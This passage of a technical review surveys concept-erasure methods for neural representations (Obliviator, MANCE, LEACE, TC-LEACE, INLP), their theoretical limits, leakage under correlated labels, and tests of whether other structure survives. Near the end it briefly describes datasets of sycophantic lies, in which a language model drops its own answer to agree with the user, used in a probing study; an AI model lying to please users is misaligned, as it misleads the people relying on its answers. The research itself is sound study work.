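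The inputs are the vectors, the attribute labels and, optionally, the task labels. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute. The loss also rewards dependence on the original vectors, on the vectors at the start of the round and, if available, on the task label.
2. Among smooth functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with the attribute, find those most strongly related to the information worth keeping. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

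The second step makes useful information accessible again before the next round of erasure. Akbari and colleagues also tried training a single network without these rounds, but it never removed gender completely.

The guarantee holds only if the true HSIC is zero. The software estimates HSIC from a finite sample with a few thousand random features, so a low estimate is evidence of independence but not proof. The edited vectors can also have a different number of coordinates from the originals. Avitan and colleagues note that a user then cannot put them back into the network.

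Akbari and colleagues tested every eraser with three neural-network probes and seven support vector machines with curved boundaries, and reported the highest accuracy among them. Obliviator reached chance on all three of their datasets. On the biographies, with BERT left unchanged, the best of the earlier methods, which included KRaM, was still about 8 points above chance, whereas KRaM's gender accuracy in the table above is only 2.9 points above chance. The two comparisons used different implementations and different probes, and Akbari and colleagues show how much the probe can matter. After one erasure with a deep network, their neural-network probes were at chance while a support vector machine scored around 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the erasure had left information the neural networks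 had initially failed to learn.

### An erasure-utility curve

Running an eraser in rounds lets researchers measure task accuracy at each level of leakage. Akbari and colleagues did this with tweets represented by DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji. They used Obliviator to erase dialect, without giving it the sentiment labels. They also varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were related. In the 80% column, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

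| Dialect accuracy reached | Sentiment, 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

In the 50% split, removing nearly all the dialect information lowers sentiment accuracy by less than one point. In the 60% split, the losses grow with further removal. Reducing dialect accuracy to 75% lowers sentiment accuracy by 0.9 points, the next ten-point reduction lowers it by another 1.7, and the ten after that by another 3.3. In the 80% split, the total loss is 14.6 points.

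The last traces also take the most computing time to remove. On the biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

The trade-off curve depends on the network that produced the vectors. With representations from the language model DeepSeek, and with profession labels available, Obliviator removed gender completely with only a mild drop in profession accuracy. The drop was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

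### Staying near natural representations

MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, limits where an edit can move a representation. It assumes that the representations of real inputs occupy a thin, curved region called a manifold. Moving a vector off this manifold could damage many properties at once, including unlabelled ones.

The method takes the vectors and a two-valued attribute, and keeps an unedited copy of the vectors for reference. In each round, it makes the following edit to every vector x:

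1. A neural-network probe, retrained every eight rounds, gives the direction in which its prediction of the attribute changes fastest.
2. The nearest neighbours of x among the unedited vectors show how real representations vary nearby. The method keeps the few directions in which they vary most.
3. It projects the probe's direction onto these local directions, giving more weight to those with more variation, and scales the result to length 1. Call it d.
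4. It subtracts part of the component of x along d: x ← x − λ(x·d)d. The step size λ keeps the movement below a fixed fraction of the average distance from x to its neighbours.

No theorem guarantees the result. MANCE++, the strongest version, first applies LEACE and deletes two directions of unequal covariance. Avitan and colleagues allowed a control concept such as profession to lose at most 3 points of accuracy. Under that limit, accuracy on the attribute was on average 0.1 points from chance after MANCE++, compared with 1.0 after LEACE followed by MANCE and 19.0 after LEACE alone. MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 language-model settings.

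These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For each iterative eraser, the experiment measured every round on the test set and reported the allowed round with the least leakage, so some rounds will have shown little leakage by chance. Neural networks also both guided the erasure and tested it, and Obliviator's experiments show that such probes can miss what a support vector machine finds. The comparison with Obliviator is unclear because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One shows Obliviator within the 3-point limit in 13 settings, with no leakage, and another shows it within the limit in all 39, with average leakage of 4.0 points.

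To test whether staying near the manifold helps, Avitan and colleagues ran a version that followed the probe's direction anywhere in the space. It left 9.8 points of leakage and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings. This supports their hypothesis, but this version also used one step size for all vectors, so the individual limits on movement may explain part of the difference. MANCE took about eight minutes on a recent graphics processor for a job that LEACE finishes in seconds.

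### The unavoidable loss

In 2023, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues called it an open question how much information an eraser must distort to remove a concept fully. Information theory gives a simple lower limit. Let X be the original vector, treated as one of finitely many possible values, A the attribute and Z an edited vector computed from X. If Z is independent of A, then

I(X; Z) = I(X; Z | A) ≤ H(X | A) = H(X) − I(X; A),

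where H is uncertainty in bits. The first step holds because Z carries no information about A, and A adds nothing about Z once X is known. Perfect erasure must therefore lose at least I(X; A), the information that the vector held about the attribute. For photos and drawings, that is at most 1 bit.

By the same argument, at most H(Y | A) bits of information about a task label Y can remain after the attribute A is erased. If a dataset has equally many dogs and houses, and 80% of the dogs are photos and 80% of the houses are drawings, then erasing whether an image is a photo or a drawing leaves at most 0.72 of the 1 bit that distinguishes dogs from houses.

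Reaching the limit may require randomness. Suppose photos have two possible vectors, equally likely, and drawings have three others, also equally likely. A fixed map gives each output a probability of 0, ½ or 1 among photos, and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 among drawings. The probabilities match only at 0 and 1, so the one perfect eraser sends everything to the same point. A random eraser can do much better by using four codes:

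| Original vector | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| Photo 2 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Drawing 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Drawing 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each code is equally common among photos and drawings, so the codes carry no information about the medium. They keep 1.29 of the original 2.29 bits, exactly the limit. Real representations take so many different values that fixed maps can usually come much closer to the limit than they do in this example.

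These limits are loose compared with the losses in practice. Gender carries at most 1 bit, yet profession accuracy fell by 14.5 points when LEOPARD removed it from the biographies at 150 dimensions. Some of that loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated. But the loss also varied with the eraser and the language model on the same kind of biographies, so much of it comes from how the model arranges the information and how the eraser removes it.

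### More freedom, more unseen damage

LEACE usually deletes only a few directions, so it can do little damage to the representation. A network trained to remove nonlinear traces can fold, merge or stretch any part of the space, and its training objective protects only the information it explicitly covers.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used existing estimators of mutual information to train erasers that remove gender information from GloVe vectors while keeping information about the original vectors. With one estimator, KNIFE, gender accuracy fell to chance (50.2%), but the correlation with human judgements of word similarity also fell, from 0.70 to 0.10. KRaM left slightly more gender information, with gender accuracy at 52.6%, and kept the correlation at 0.48.

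As with SPLINCE, task accuracy is a weak check on an eraser that has used the task labels. Supervised Obliviator gave the task label a weight of 4 in the network's loss, compared with 0.02 for the original vectors and 0.05 for the vectors at the start of the round. The terms have different scales, so the weights are not directly comparable, but the loss clearly favours the task. Erasure without the task labels reduced task accuracy more, and that result is a better guide to what happens to properties nobody chose to protect.

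Even an eraser that never uses the task label can preserve performance on a simple task while discarding most other information. On the tweets, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used cascaded LEOPARD to delete all but 15 dimensions, and sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%.

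## When domain and category are correlated

Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, point out that people are much more common among the photos in PACS than among its sketches. Such correlations between medium and content undermine both conclusions drawn from preserved accuracy.

Suppose a dataset has equally many sketches and photos. Animals make up 80% of the sketches and houses 20%, while the photos have the opposite proportions. If category accuracy stays near 100% after someone tries to erase the medium, the representation must still contain some information about it. Akuzawa and colleagues prove that a representation that determines the category leaves at most H(domain | category) of uncertainty about the domain. Here the domain is the medium and the limit is 0.72 bits out of 1, so such a representation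 retains at least 0.28 bits about the medium.

High accuracy is also weaker evidence that category information survived. A classifier that labels every sketch an animal and every photo a house scores 80% on this dataset. Leftover domain information can therefore keep accuracy high even if category information is lost, unless the test set has enough sketches of houses and photos of animals.

### Why a probe for the medium learns about animals

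INLP deletes whatever direction its probe uses. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pictures in which cows stand on grass and penguins on snow. A probe for the background can use a cow's horns to predict grass, and deleting the probe's direction then also removes some information about horns.

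A probe can use the horns even when the background alone gives perfect predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that category and domain features occupy separate coordinates, that the domain features alone separate the domains perfectly, and that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. Under these assumptions, the probe gives the category features some weight if they also separate the domains among those few nearest examples, whether or not the correlation holds in the rest of the data.

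A constructed example with two coordinates shows why. The first coordinate is 1 for animals and −1 for houses. The second is positive for sketches and negative for photos.

| Picture | Share of data | Original | One INLP round | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sketch A | 20% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.67, −0.67) |
| Animal sketch B | 20% | (1, 5) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| House sketch | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.33, 1.33) |
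| Animal photo | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.33, −1.33) |
| House photo A | 20% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.67, 0.67) |
| House photo B | 20% | (−1, −5) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

A probe that uses only the second coordinate has a margin of 1, set by animal sketch A and house photo A. Tilting the probe by 45 degrees, so that it adds the two coordinates, puts both pictures farther from the boundary and raises the margin to 1.41. A support vector machine, INLP's usual probe, therefore learns the tilted direction.

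Deleting that direction damages the information about category but leaves much of the information about medium. A frozen classifier that labels a picture an animal when its first coordinate is positive falls from 100% accuracy to 40%, counting pictures at (0, 0) as half right. A refitted classifier reaches 60%, but only by labeling the pictures on the sketch side as animals. A linear probe still identifies the medium 80% of the time. A second round of INLP deletes the only remaining dimension, which reduces all of these classifiers to chance accuracy.

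Kumar and colleagues prove the general version. If the first probe uses both category and domain features, the projection mixes them, and later projections cannot undo the mixing. If the probe uses only category features, the projection damages those features and leaves the domain features unchanged.

### A classifier that should not have changed

To test this on language models, Kumar and colleagues trained each task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept, so the classifier had nothing to gain from the concept and did not use it. A good eraser should not change such a classifier's accuracy. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree.

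In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing, at every value of κ, and it fell sooner when κ was high. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every κ above 0.5. In two Twitter datasets, with the author's gender and race as concepts, accuracy ended below 60% when the labels were correlated.

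Stopping INLP at the first drop in accuracy did not solve the problem. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, changing the sentence length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. The erasure had made the classifier depend on the concept. The drop in accuracy would also mislead a researcher who took it as a sign that the classifier had been using the concept before the erasure.

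Adversarial training failed differently. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling near κ instead of reaching 50%. The task label alone would allow that accuracy, so the figure doesn't show whether other traces of the concept remained. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring task accuracy on the minority groups, where the correlation breaks. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − A / A*|,

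where A is the classifier's accuracy on those groups and A* is that of a classifier that doesn't use the concept. In the example above, the minority groups are house sketches and animal photos. After one INLP round, the refitted classifier gets all of them wrong and scores 1, although its overall accuracy is 60%.

These results cover INLP and adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways. If the classifier is frozen, some of the accuracy may also be lost because information moved to other directions rather than disappeared.

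One remedy is to fit probes for the domain and the category together and require their directions to be at right angles. In the example, tilting the medium probe by 45 degrees would force the category probe to (1, −1), which puts animal sketch B on the wrong side, so the joint fit discourages the tilt. Holstege and colleagues repeat this joint fit, using statistical tests to decide which directions belong to which label. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones on two image datasets and one text dataset. The method assumes that the network keeps domain and category features roughly at right angles, which may not be true.

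### What the category gives away by itself

LEACE trains no probe, but it too deletes category information when the labels are correlated. In the example, it deletes the direction between the sketches' mean, (0.6, 3), and the photos' mean, (−0.6, −3), and category accuracy falls to 80%. Yet every photo of an animal still has a higher first coordinate than every sketch of an animal, and the same is true of houses.

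He and colleagues distinguish two ways to infer an attribute when a representation is released. Imputation uses only the task label. For example, someone who knows that a picture shows an animal can guess that it is a sketch. Conditional leakage is what the representation reveals about the attribute among inputs with the same task label.

For two categories and two media, the strength of the association is

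β = P(animal | sketch) − P(animal | photo).

Take a random sketch and a random photo, and guess that the animal is the sketch. With β = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the sketch shows an animal and the photo a house 64% of the time. Both show the same category 32% of the time, which counts half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The general formula is

½ + |β|/2,

and He and colleagues call it the imputation ceiling. Without conditional leakage, no score computed from the representation can exceed it.

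An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but one below it does not rule leakage out. After LEACE in the example, ranking pictures by their first coordinate gives an AUROC of only 0.44 for telling photos from sketches, but 1.0 within each category. The overall figure hides this perfect separation because it includes many comparisons between an animal and a house. He and colleagues instead report a conditional AUROC, which compares only inputs with the same task label.

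Even when domain and category are uncorrelated, the edited vector can still reveal the domain when combined with the category. Suppose the domain is the medium, medium and category are independent and equally balanced, and the edited vector is a single bit that is 1 for animal sketches and house photos and 0 for animal photos and house sketches. The bit alone gives no information about the medium, but the bit and the category together determine it exactly.

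### Two guarantees that exclude each other

A user might want LEACE's guarantee to hold both across the whole dataset and within each category. He et al. prove that when the domain and category labels are binary and correlated, both can hold only if the edited vectors have the same mean in each category, which leaves no linear task signal.

The proof applies to any linear score computed from the edited vectors. Suppose that within each category the score has the same average for sketches and photos, g₁ for animals and g₀ for houses. The overall averages for sketches and photos then differ by β(g₁ − g₀). The global guarantee requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same average for animals and houses.

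With g₁ = 1 and g₀ = 0 in the 80/20 dataset, sketches average 0.8 and photos 0.2. Any eraser that meets the global guarantee must cancel this difference of 0.6. LEACE does so by giving animal photos a higher average than animal sketches (1.33 versus 0.33 in the first coordinate), which creates the leakage within the category.

The conflict arises with any eraser, so SPLINCE, which preserves the linear task signal by design, must leak information about the medium within at least one category. If the edited vectors are completely independent of the medium but still carry information about the category, they must also carry information about the medium once the category is known.

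### Erasing within each category

Task-conditional LEACE, which He and colleagues call TC-LEACE, drops the global guarantee and removes the attribute's linear signal within each category. For each value y of the task label Y, it computes the covariance c_y between the representation X and the attribute Z among inputs with that label. It then applies the LEACE formula, but projects onto the span of Wc₀ and Wc₁ instead of WΣ_XZ, where W is again the whitening matrix. For two categories and a binary attribute, this removes at most two directions. Fitting the map requires task and attribute labels, but it can be applied to new inputs without them.

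In the example, both covariances point along the second coordinate. TC-LEACE moves every animal to (1, 1.8) and every house to (−1, −1.8). Category accuracy stays at 100%, and the vectors contain no information about the medium beyond what the category provides. An overall probe for the medium still reaches an AUROC of 0.80, which is exactly the ceiling, so the erasure would fail the usual test.

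Akuzawa and colleagues pursued a similar aim in adversarial training in 2019. They trained the network so that the domain classifier's output would match the domain frequencies for the input's category, rather than to fool the classifier completely. For example, if 80% of animal images were sketches, the classifier should give an animal image an 80% probability of being a sketch. The benefit on PACS was small and inconsistent. Average accuracy on an unseen domain was 68.0%, compared with 67.2% when they aimed for complete invariance and 67.4% for ordinary training. With sketches as the unseen domain, ordinary training did better, at 61.4% against 60.1%.

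### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on the pneumothorax task described earlier, with the chest tube as the attribute, using 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appeared in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88%) and in 11% of those without one. These figures give β ≈ 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.886.

They computed representations with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs, and tested the edits on new patients. All figures below are AUROCs. Each attack uses a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

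| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, an attacker can still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE nevertheless passes two common audits. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. On new patients, the overall attack scores 0.804, below the ceiling, so the attacker appears to learn less than the diagnosis alone would reveal. TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE on the overall test and about equal on the same-diagnosis test.

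The linear classifier's loss under LEACE came mainly from treated patients, those with a tube. Its AUROC for distinguishing images with both a pneumothorax and a tube from images with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For images with a pneumothorax but no tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. With TC-LEACE, the two AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.854.

A hospital can estimate this cost before erasing anything. If the task score has normal distributions with equal spread, and separates the diagnoses by Δ standard deviations both with and without a tube, its AUROC for telling treated pneumothoraces from clear images after LEACE should be about

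Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).

A stronger association between domain and category brings this closer to guessing. He and colleagues used a version that allows the separation to differ between images with and without a tube. It predicted a loss of 0.146 from comparisons between the two groups, and the measured loss was 0.128.

TC-LEACE did not solve the privacy problem, since an AUROC of 0.767 is still a serious disclosure. This is partly because nonlinear information remains, and partly because few patients had a tube but no pneumothorax, which left only about 100 images to fit the eraser's direction for that group. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they released, the neural network's conditional AUROC was 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE.

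They also tried subtracting the mean difference according to each image's true tube label, which for two groups is the same edit as Oracle LEACE. The neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944, so the tube became easier to detect after an edit intended to hide it.

The evidence for TC-LEACE is weaker where the labels are only loosely related. He and colleagues tested it on 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of celebrities. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between attribute groups. In the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

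### Choosing what to erase

The simplest option is to balance the data used to fit the eraser, so that every category is equally common in every medium. The difference between the group means then no longer includes a difference in category. Balancing by discarding images can remove most of the data. Only 170 of the 19,237 radiographs show a tube and no pneumothorax, so a set with equal numbers of all four combinations would contain 680 images. Weighting keeps every image but still relies on those 170 for one combination. As noted earlier, LEACE can leave differences between the media within each category even when the data are balanced.

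Erasing within each category handles those differences, but requires enough examples of every combination of category and domain. An extension of TC-LEACE to PACS, which has seven categories and four domains, would delete up to 21 directions and estimate each category's directions using only that category's pictures. The results on celebrity photographs suggest that this approach makes most sense when category and domain are strongly associated.

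Both options leave the association between category and domain in place, so the user has to accept that recipients can infer the domain from the category. Accepting this is reasonable for the hospital if it has already decided to share the diagnosis. It should then judge the release by the conditional AUROC, computed separately for each diagnosis with nonlinear attackers. If it cannot accept an AUROC of 0.886 for chest tubes, it shouldn't release the diagnosis either, because recipients can reach that AUROC from the diagnosis alone.

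Global erasure still suits a user who wants decisions to be unrelated to the attribute even where the true labels are related to it, as some fairness policies require. The lower task accuracy then results from the policy and does not by itself show that the eraser is faulty.

### When the classifier needs the domain

Sometimes a representation should keep information about the domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the best answer for the same input depends on the domain. For example, if each annotator is a domain, one may label a sentence positive and another may label it negative, and a classifier that receives only the sentence cannot match both.

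They prove a minimum benefit from domain information. Suppose the most likely label is always at least γ more probable than the second most likely, and two domains drawn at random for the same input have different best labels with probability at least ε. Then the best classifier with domain information has an error rate at least γε/2 lower than the best one without it. For example, suppose there are two possible labels and two equally common domains, the domains' best labels differ on 20% of inputs, and each best label is 90% likely. Then γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, so domain information is guaranteed to reduce error by at least 4 percentage points. The actual reduction is 8 points, because without the domain the classifier can only guess on the inputs where the best labels differ.

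In one experiment on sentiment labels, adding the annotator's age, region and other personal details to the sentence raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Another method that used the same kind of information reached 54.2%, and the best earlier result was 64.6%, so such a large gain needs independent confirmation. For Amazon reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised the accuracy of star-rating predictions from 72.2% to 73.4%.

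Zhu and colleagues added a description of the medium, such as "a pencil sketch", to the representation of each PACS image and trained a linear classifier. Accuracy on an unseen domain rose from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of DINOv2 and from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large version, and it stayed at 98.6% with a large CLIP model. These small gains match what the theory predicts when one classifier can work for every medium. Erasing the medium from PACS therefore need not lower accuracy much, but erasing the annotator from the sentiment data would lower it even if the eraser damaged nothing else.

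## Testing whether other structure survived

Probing for the erased attribute and measuring accuracy on the task label do not show whether the other information in a representation survived. Several other tests provide evidence about this, but none detects every kind of damage.

### Accuracy on control concepts

The most direct test is to compare how well a probe predicts a control concept, such as an animal's pose, before and after the edit. Avitan and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

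ΔY = Y_edit − Y_clean,

where Y_clean is the accuracy on the original representations and Y_edit the accuracy on the edited ones. Only losses count as damage:

D_Y = max(0, −ΔY).

They compare erasers under fixed budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points. For an iterative eraser, they report the round with the least leakage among those within the budget. They also report coverage, the number of settings in which an eraser meets the budget, because some erasers fail to meet it in some settings. Average leakage means little without coverage, because an eraser that exceeds the budget in every hard setting is averaged only over the easy ones.

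The budget affects the result. With a budget of 1 point, MANCE++ met the limit in 33 of 39 language-model settings and left 1.6 points of leakage on average. With 10 points, it met the limit in all 39 and left no leakage.

On celebrity photographs, Avitan and colleagues tested each of 40 attributes against two sets of controls: the five other attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. Under the 3-point budget, MANCE++ covered all 40 attributes with the least correlated controls and 34 with the most correlated. Obliviator covered 29 and 15, respectively.

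Complete erasure must lower accuracy on a strongly correlated control attribute. For the attribute "male", the most correlated control is wearing lipstick, with a correlation of about 0.80. Suppose that half the people are men and half wear lipstick, so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men wear it. If the edited vectors are independent of gender, any classifier that uses them must predict lipstick for the same share q of women and men. For q between 0.1 and 0.9, its accuracy is at most 1 − (0.9 − q) for women and 1 − (q − 0.1) for men, which averages 60%. An eraser that kept lipstick accuracy near 90% could not have removed gender completely. It helps to report accuracy on both correlated and uncorrelated controls, because a loss on a correlated control may be a necessary result of erasure, while a loss on an uncorrelated one suggests that the edit damaged unrelated information.

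Averaging can hide damage to a single control attribute. If one of five attributes loses 15 points and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 3 points, which is within the budget. A 1-point budget for each attribute would be hard to enforce, though, because the photograph test sets are small. With 300 images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.7 points.

Avitan and colleagues also use the control's accuracy to choose which round to report, so it is no longer an independent check on that round. A second control concept, tested only after that choice, would provide an independent check.

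### Random erasures of the same size

When a control concept loses accuracy, comparing the result with a random deletion of the same rank, like those in the *LEACE* experiments, helps show whether the choice of directions was responsible. But two subspaces of equal rank can contain very different amounts of variance. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space contains 0.13% of the variance on average. If the direction that separates photos from drawings contains 10%, deleting it moves the data about 77 times as far in mean squared distance. It could then do more damage just because the edit is larger.

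Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, mostly studied how fine-tuning changes the layers of a network. In a supporting experiment, Billa used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from each layer of BERT, and measured how much closer together this brought the two members of a minimal pair (inputs that differ in little besides the concept). Billa also used "energy-matched" random erasure, which presumably means that the random edits changed the vectors by a comparable amount.

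At layer 11, erasing negation shrank these distances by 9.9%, erasing sentiment by 6.8% and erasing entailment by 3.1%. The random edits shrank them by 0.1%, so the choice of direction mattered much more than the size of the edit. Because the distances measure the erased concept itself, this result confirms that the edits affected the concepts they targeted but doesn't show whether other structure survived.

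Billa tested specificity separately, with five tasks and 11 checks, of which three failed:

- In one task, BERT had to fill in "not" or "never" in template sentences. Its accuracy before erasure was 96.3%, which Billa says left no room to detect a drop.
- In a task on sentence pairs, erasing negation lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6 but helped at some other layers. Averaged over the deeper layers, the effect had the wrong sign.
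- Erasing entailment changed the representations more than the check allowed. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.95 between vectors before and after the edit. Billa reports that three layers fell below it, but the values listed are 0.941, 0.953 and 0.964, so only one did.

An accuracy of 96.3% has plenty of room to fall, so the first task was more likely too easy. BERT could lose much of its information about negation and still complete the templates. If someone had used the same task as a control for a different erasure, its steady accuracy would have looked like evidence that this information had survived. In the second failure, averaging over layers obscured a drop of 13.3 points at layer 6.

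A random control can also give different results for different kinds of content. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes a test on an image generator. While the generator drew 40 dogs and 40 trucks, the experimenters pushed its internal activity along a direction selected to produce cats, or equally hard along a random direction. The selected direction replaced dogs with cats, while the random one left the dogs intact and added no cats. With trucks, both directions did equal damage, but only the selected one added cats, in five images. The paper concludes that damage grows with the strength of the push, while unwanted cats depend on its direction and appear mostly in related content. The dog results don't quite fit the claim about damage, because the random push was as strong as the selected one but left the dogs intact. The test was also an early prototype that added a concept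 instead of erasing one. Still, a comparison that used only trucks would have missed most of the effect of direction.

### Distances and neighbourhoods

The alignment score of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues requires no labels. For each input, they list its k nearest neighbours among the original representations and again among the edited ones. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

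A_k(f) = average of |knn(x) ∩ knn(f(x))| / k,

where f is the eraser and knn(x) is the list for x. If all neighbours stay the same, the score is 1. If the edited vectors are random, it is k/n on average for n inputs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set k to half of n, so random vectors score 0.5. In a synthetic test, they deleted the directions of greatest variance and compared the score with the accuracy of a classifier. The two had a correlation of about 0.99.

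They applied the score to GloVe word vectors after removing gender. The last column shows the correlation with human judgements of word similarity, which they did not use to fit the erasers.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Alignment | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| R-LACE | 95.5% | 0.93 | not reported |
| INLP | 86.3% | 0.85 | not reported |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
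| CLUB | 98.1% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| KNIFE | 50.2% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Random vectors | 50.2% | 0.50 | not reported |

CLUB, another mutual-information estimator, failed to erase gender, which a probe still identified 98.1% of the time. Yet the edit made the words' neighbours almost random and nearly eliminated the word similarities, damage that the probe's accuracy alone would not reveal. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the edit kept the words in separate clusters by gender but scrambled the arrangement within each cluster.

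A low alignment score does not always mean that erasure damaged other structure. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photos and drawings, and the medium affects distances so strongly that the half of the data nearest to any photo is all the photos. An ideal eraser removes the medium and leaves distances that depend only on content. The half nearest to that photo then contains equal numbers of photos and drawings, so only half of the original neighbours remain and the eraser scores 0.5, the same as random vectors. The text erasures by Fan and colleagues improved Recall@1 by changing which documents were neighbours. A fairer test compares neighbours within each medium, where removing the medium should not change the order of the distances.

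Setting k to half of the data also makes the score insensitive to fine structure. With 10,000 pictures, each picture's list contains 5,000 neighbours. If every dog's list already includes all the other dogs, an eraser could merge all breeds into one point and barely change the lists. Shorter lists would reveal the merger, so it makes sense to report the score for several values of k.

Two other measures compare whole sets of vectors. Billa used both to track changes during fine-tuning. Procrustes distance centres the two sets, scales them to the same total size, and rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining distance is 0 if the sets match exactly and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. Linear CKA compares the inner products between all pairs of inputs. For centred data X and Y, with one input per row, it is

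CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the sets match up to rotation and scale.

CKA and Procrustes distance can both miss the complete loss of a property. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and only one of them contains the pose. Deleting that coordinate removes all information about the pose, yet gives a CKA of 0.995 and a Procrustes distance of 0.10. CKA can also drop when no information is lost, and multiplying one of the 100 coordinates by ten lowers it to 0.20. Billa justifies using a second measure by citing a 2023 paper by Davari and colleagues, which showed that CKA can be manipulated without much change in what a network does.

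Both measures are also unaffected by rotation, which can make a frozen classifier fail. They are most useful for detecting that something changed, and the evaluator then has to use probes to find out what.

### Probes that stop transferring

Control probes can all succeed and still miss a change in how the concepts they test relate to each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides an example in its study of how the language model Llama 3.3 70B represents whether a statement is true. The experiment used five types of statements: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Four of the types had about 1,200 statements each, half true and half false, and the ethical set had 4,000. The experiment also used several datasets of lying, including sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the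 user.

One linear probe was trained on each dataset and tested on all of them. Before any erasure, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes for the five basic types also worked on each other's statements. For example, the probe trained on definitional truths reached 0.99 on empirical ones. Transfer to and from sycophantic lies was much worse, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

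The researchers then used LEACE to erase one of the five types, trained new probes for every dataset on the edited vectors, and repeated all the tests. The results were:

- On the erased type, AUROC fell to about 0.5, as intended.
- On each of the other datasets, a probe trained and tested on that dataset did as well as before. The paper describes this performance as "essentially unchanged".
- Between datasets, some probes still transferred well, while others that had transferred before now failed completely. Which ones failed depended on both the erased type and the training type.

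An evaluator who treated the other kinds of truth as control concepts and measured each one separately would have found no damage at all.

The paper explains this by overlapping directions. For example, logical, definitional and empirical truth could share one direction, definitional and fictional truth could share a second, and a third could be used only for empirical truth. A definitional probe that uses the first two directions would transfer to both empirical and fictional statements. Erasing logical truth would delete the first direction. New probes could still identify definitional truths from the second direction and empirical truths from the third, so both would score as well as before. The new definitional probe would still transfer to fictional statements but no longer to empirical ones.

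To test this account, the paper divides the space into subspaces, each shared by a particular set c of datasets. If w_{A,c} is how much a probe trained on dataset A relies on subspace c, then its performance above chance on dataset B is roughly

transfer(A → B) ≈ Σ w_{A,c}, over all sets c that contain both A and B.

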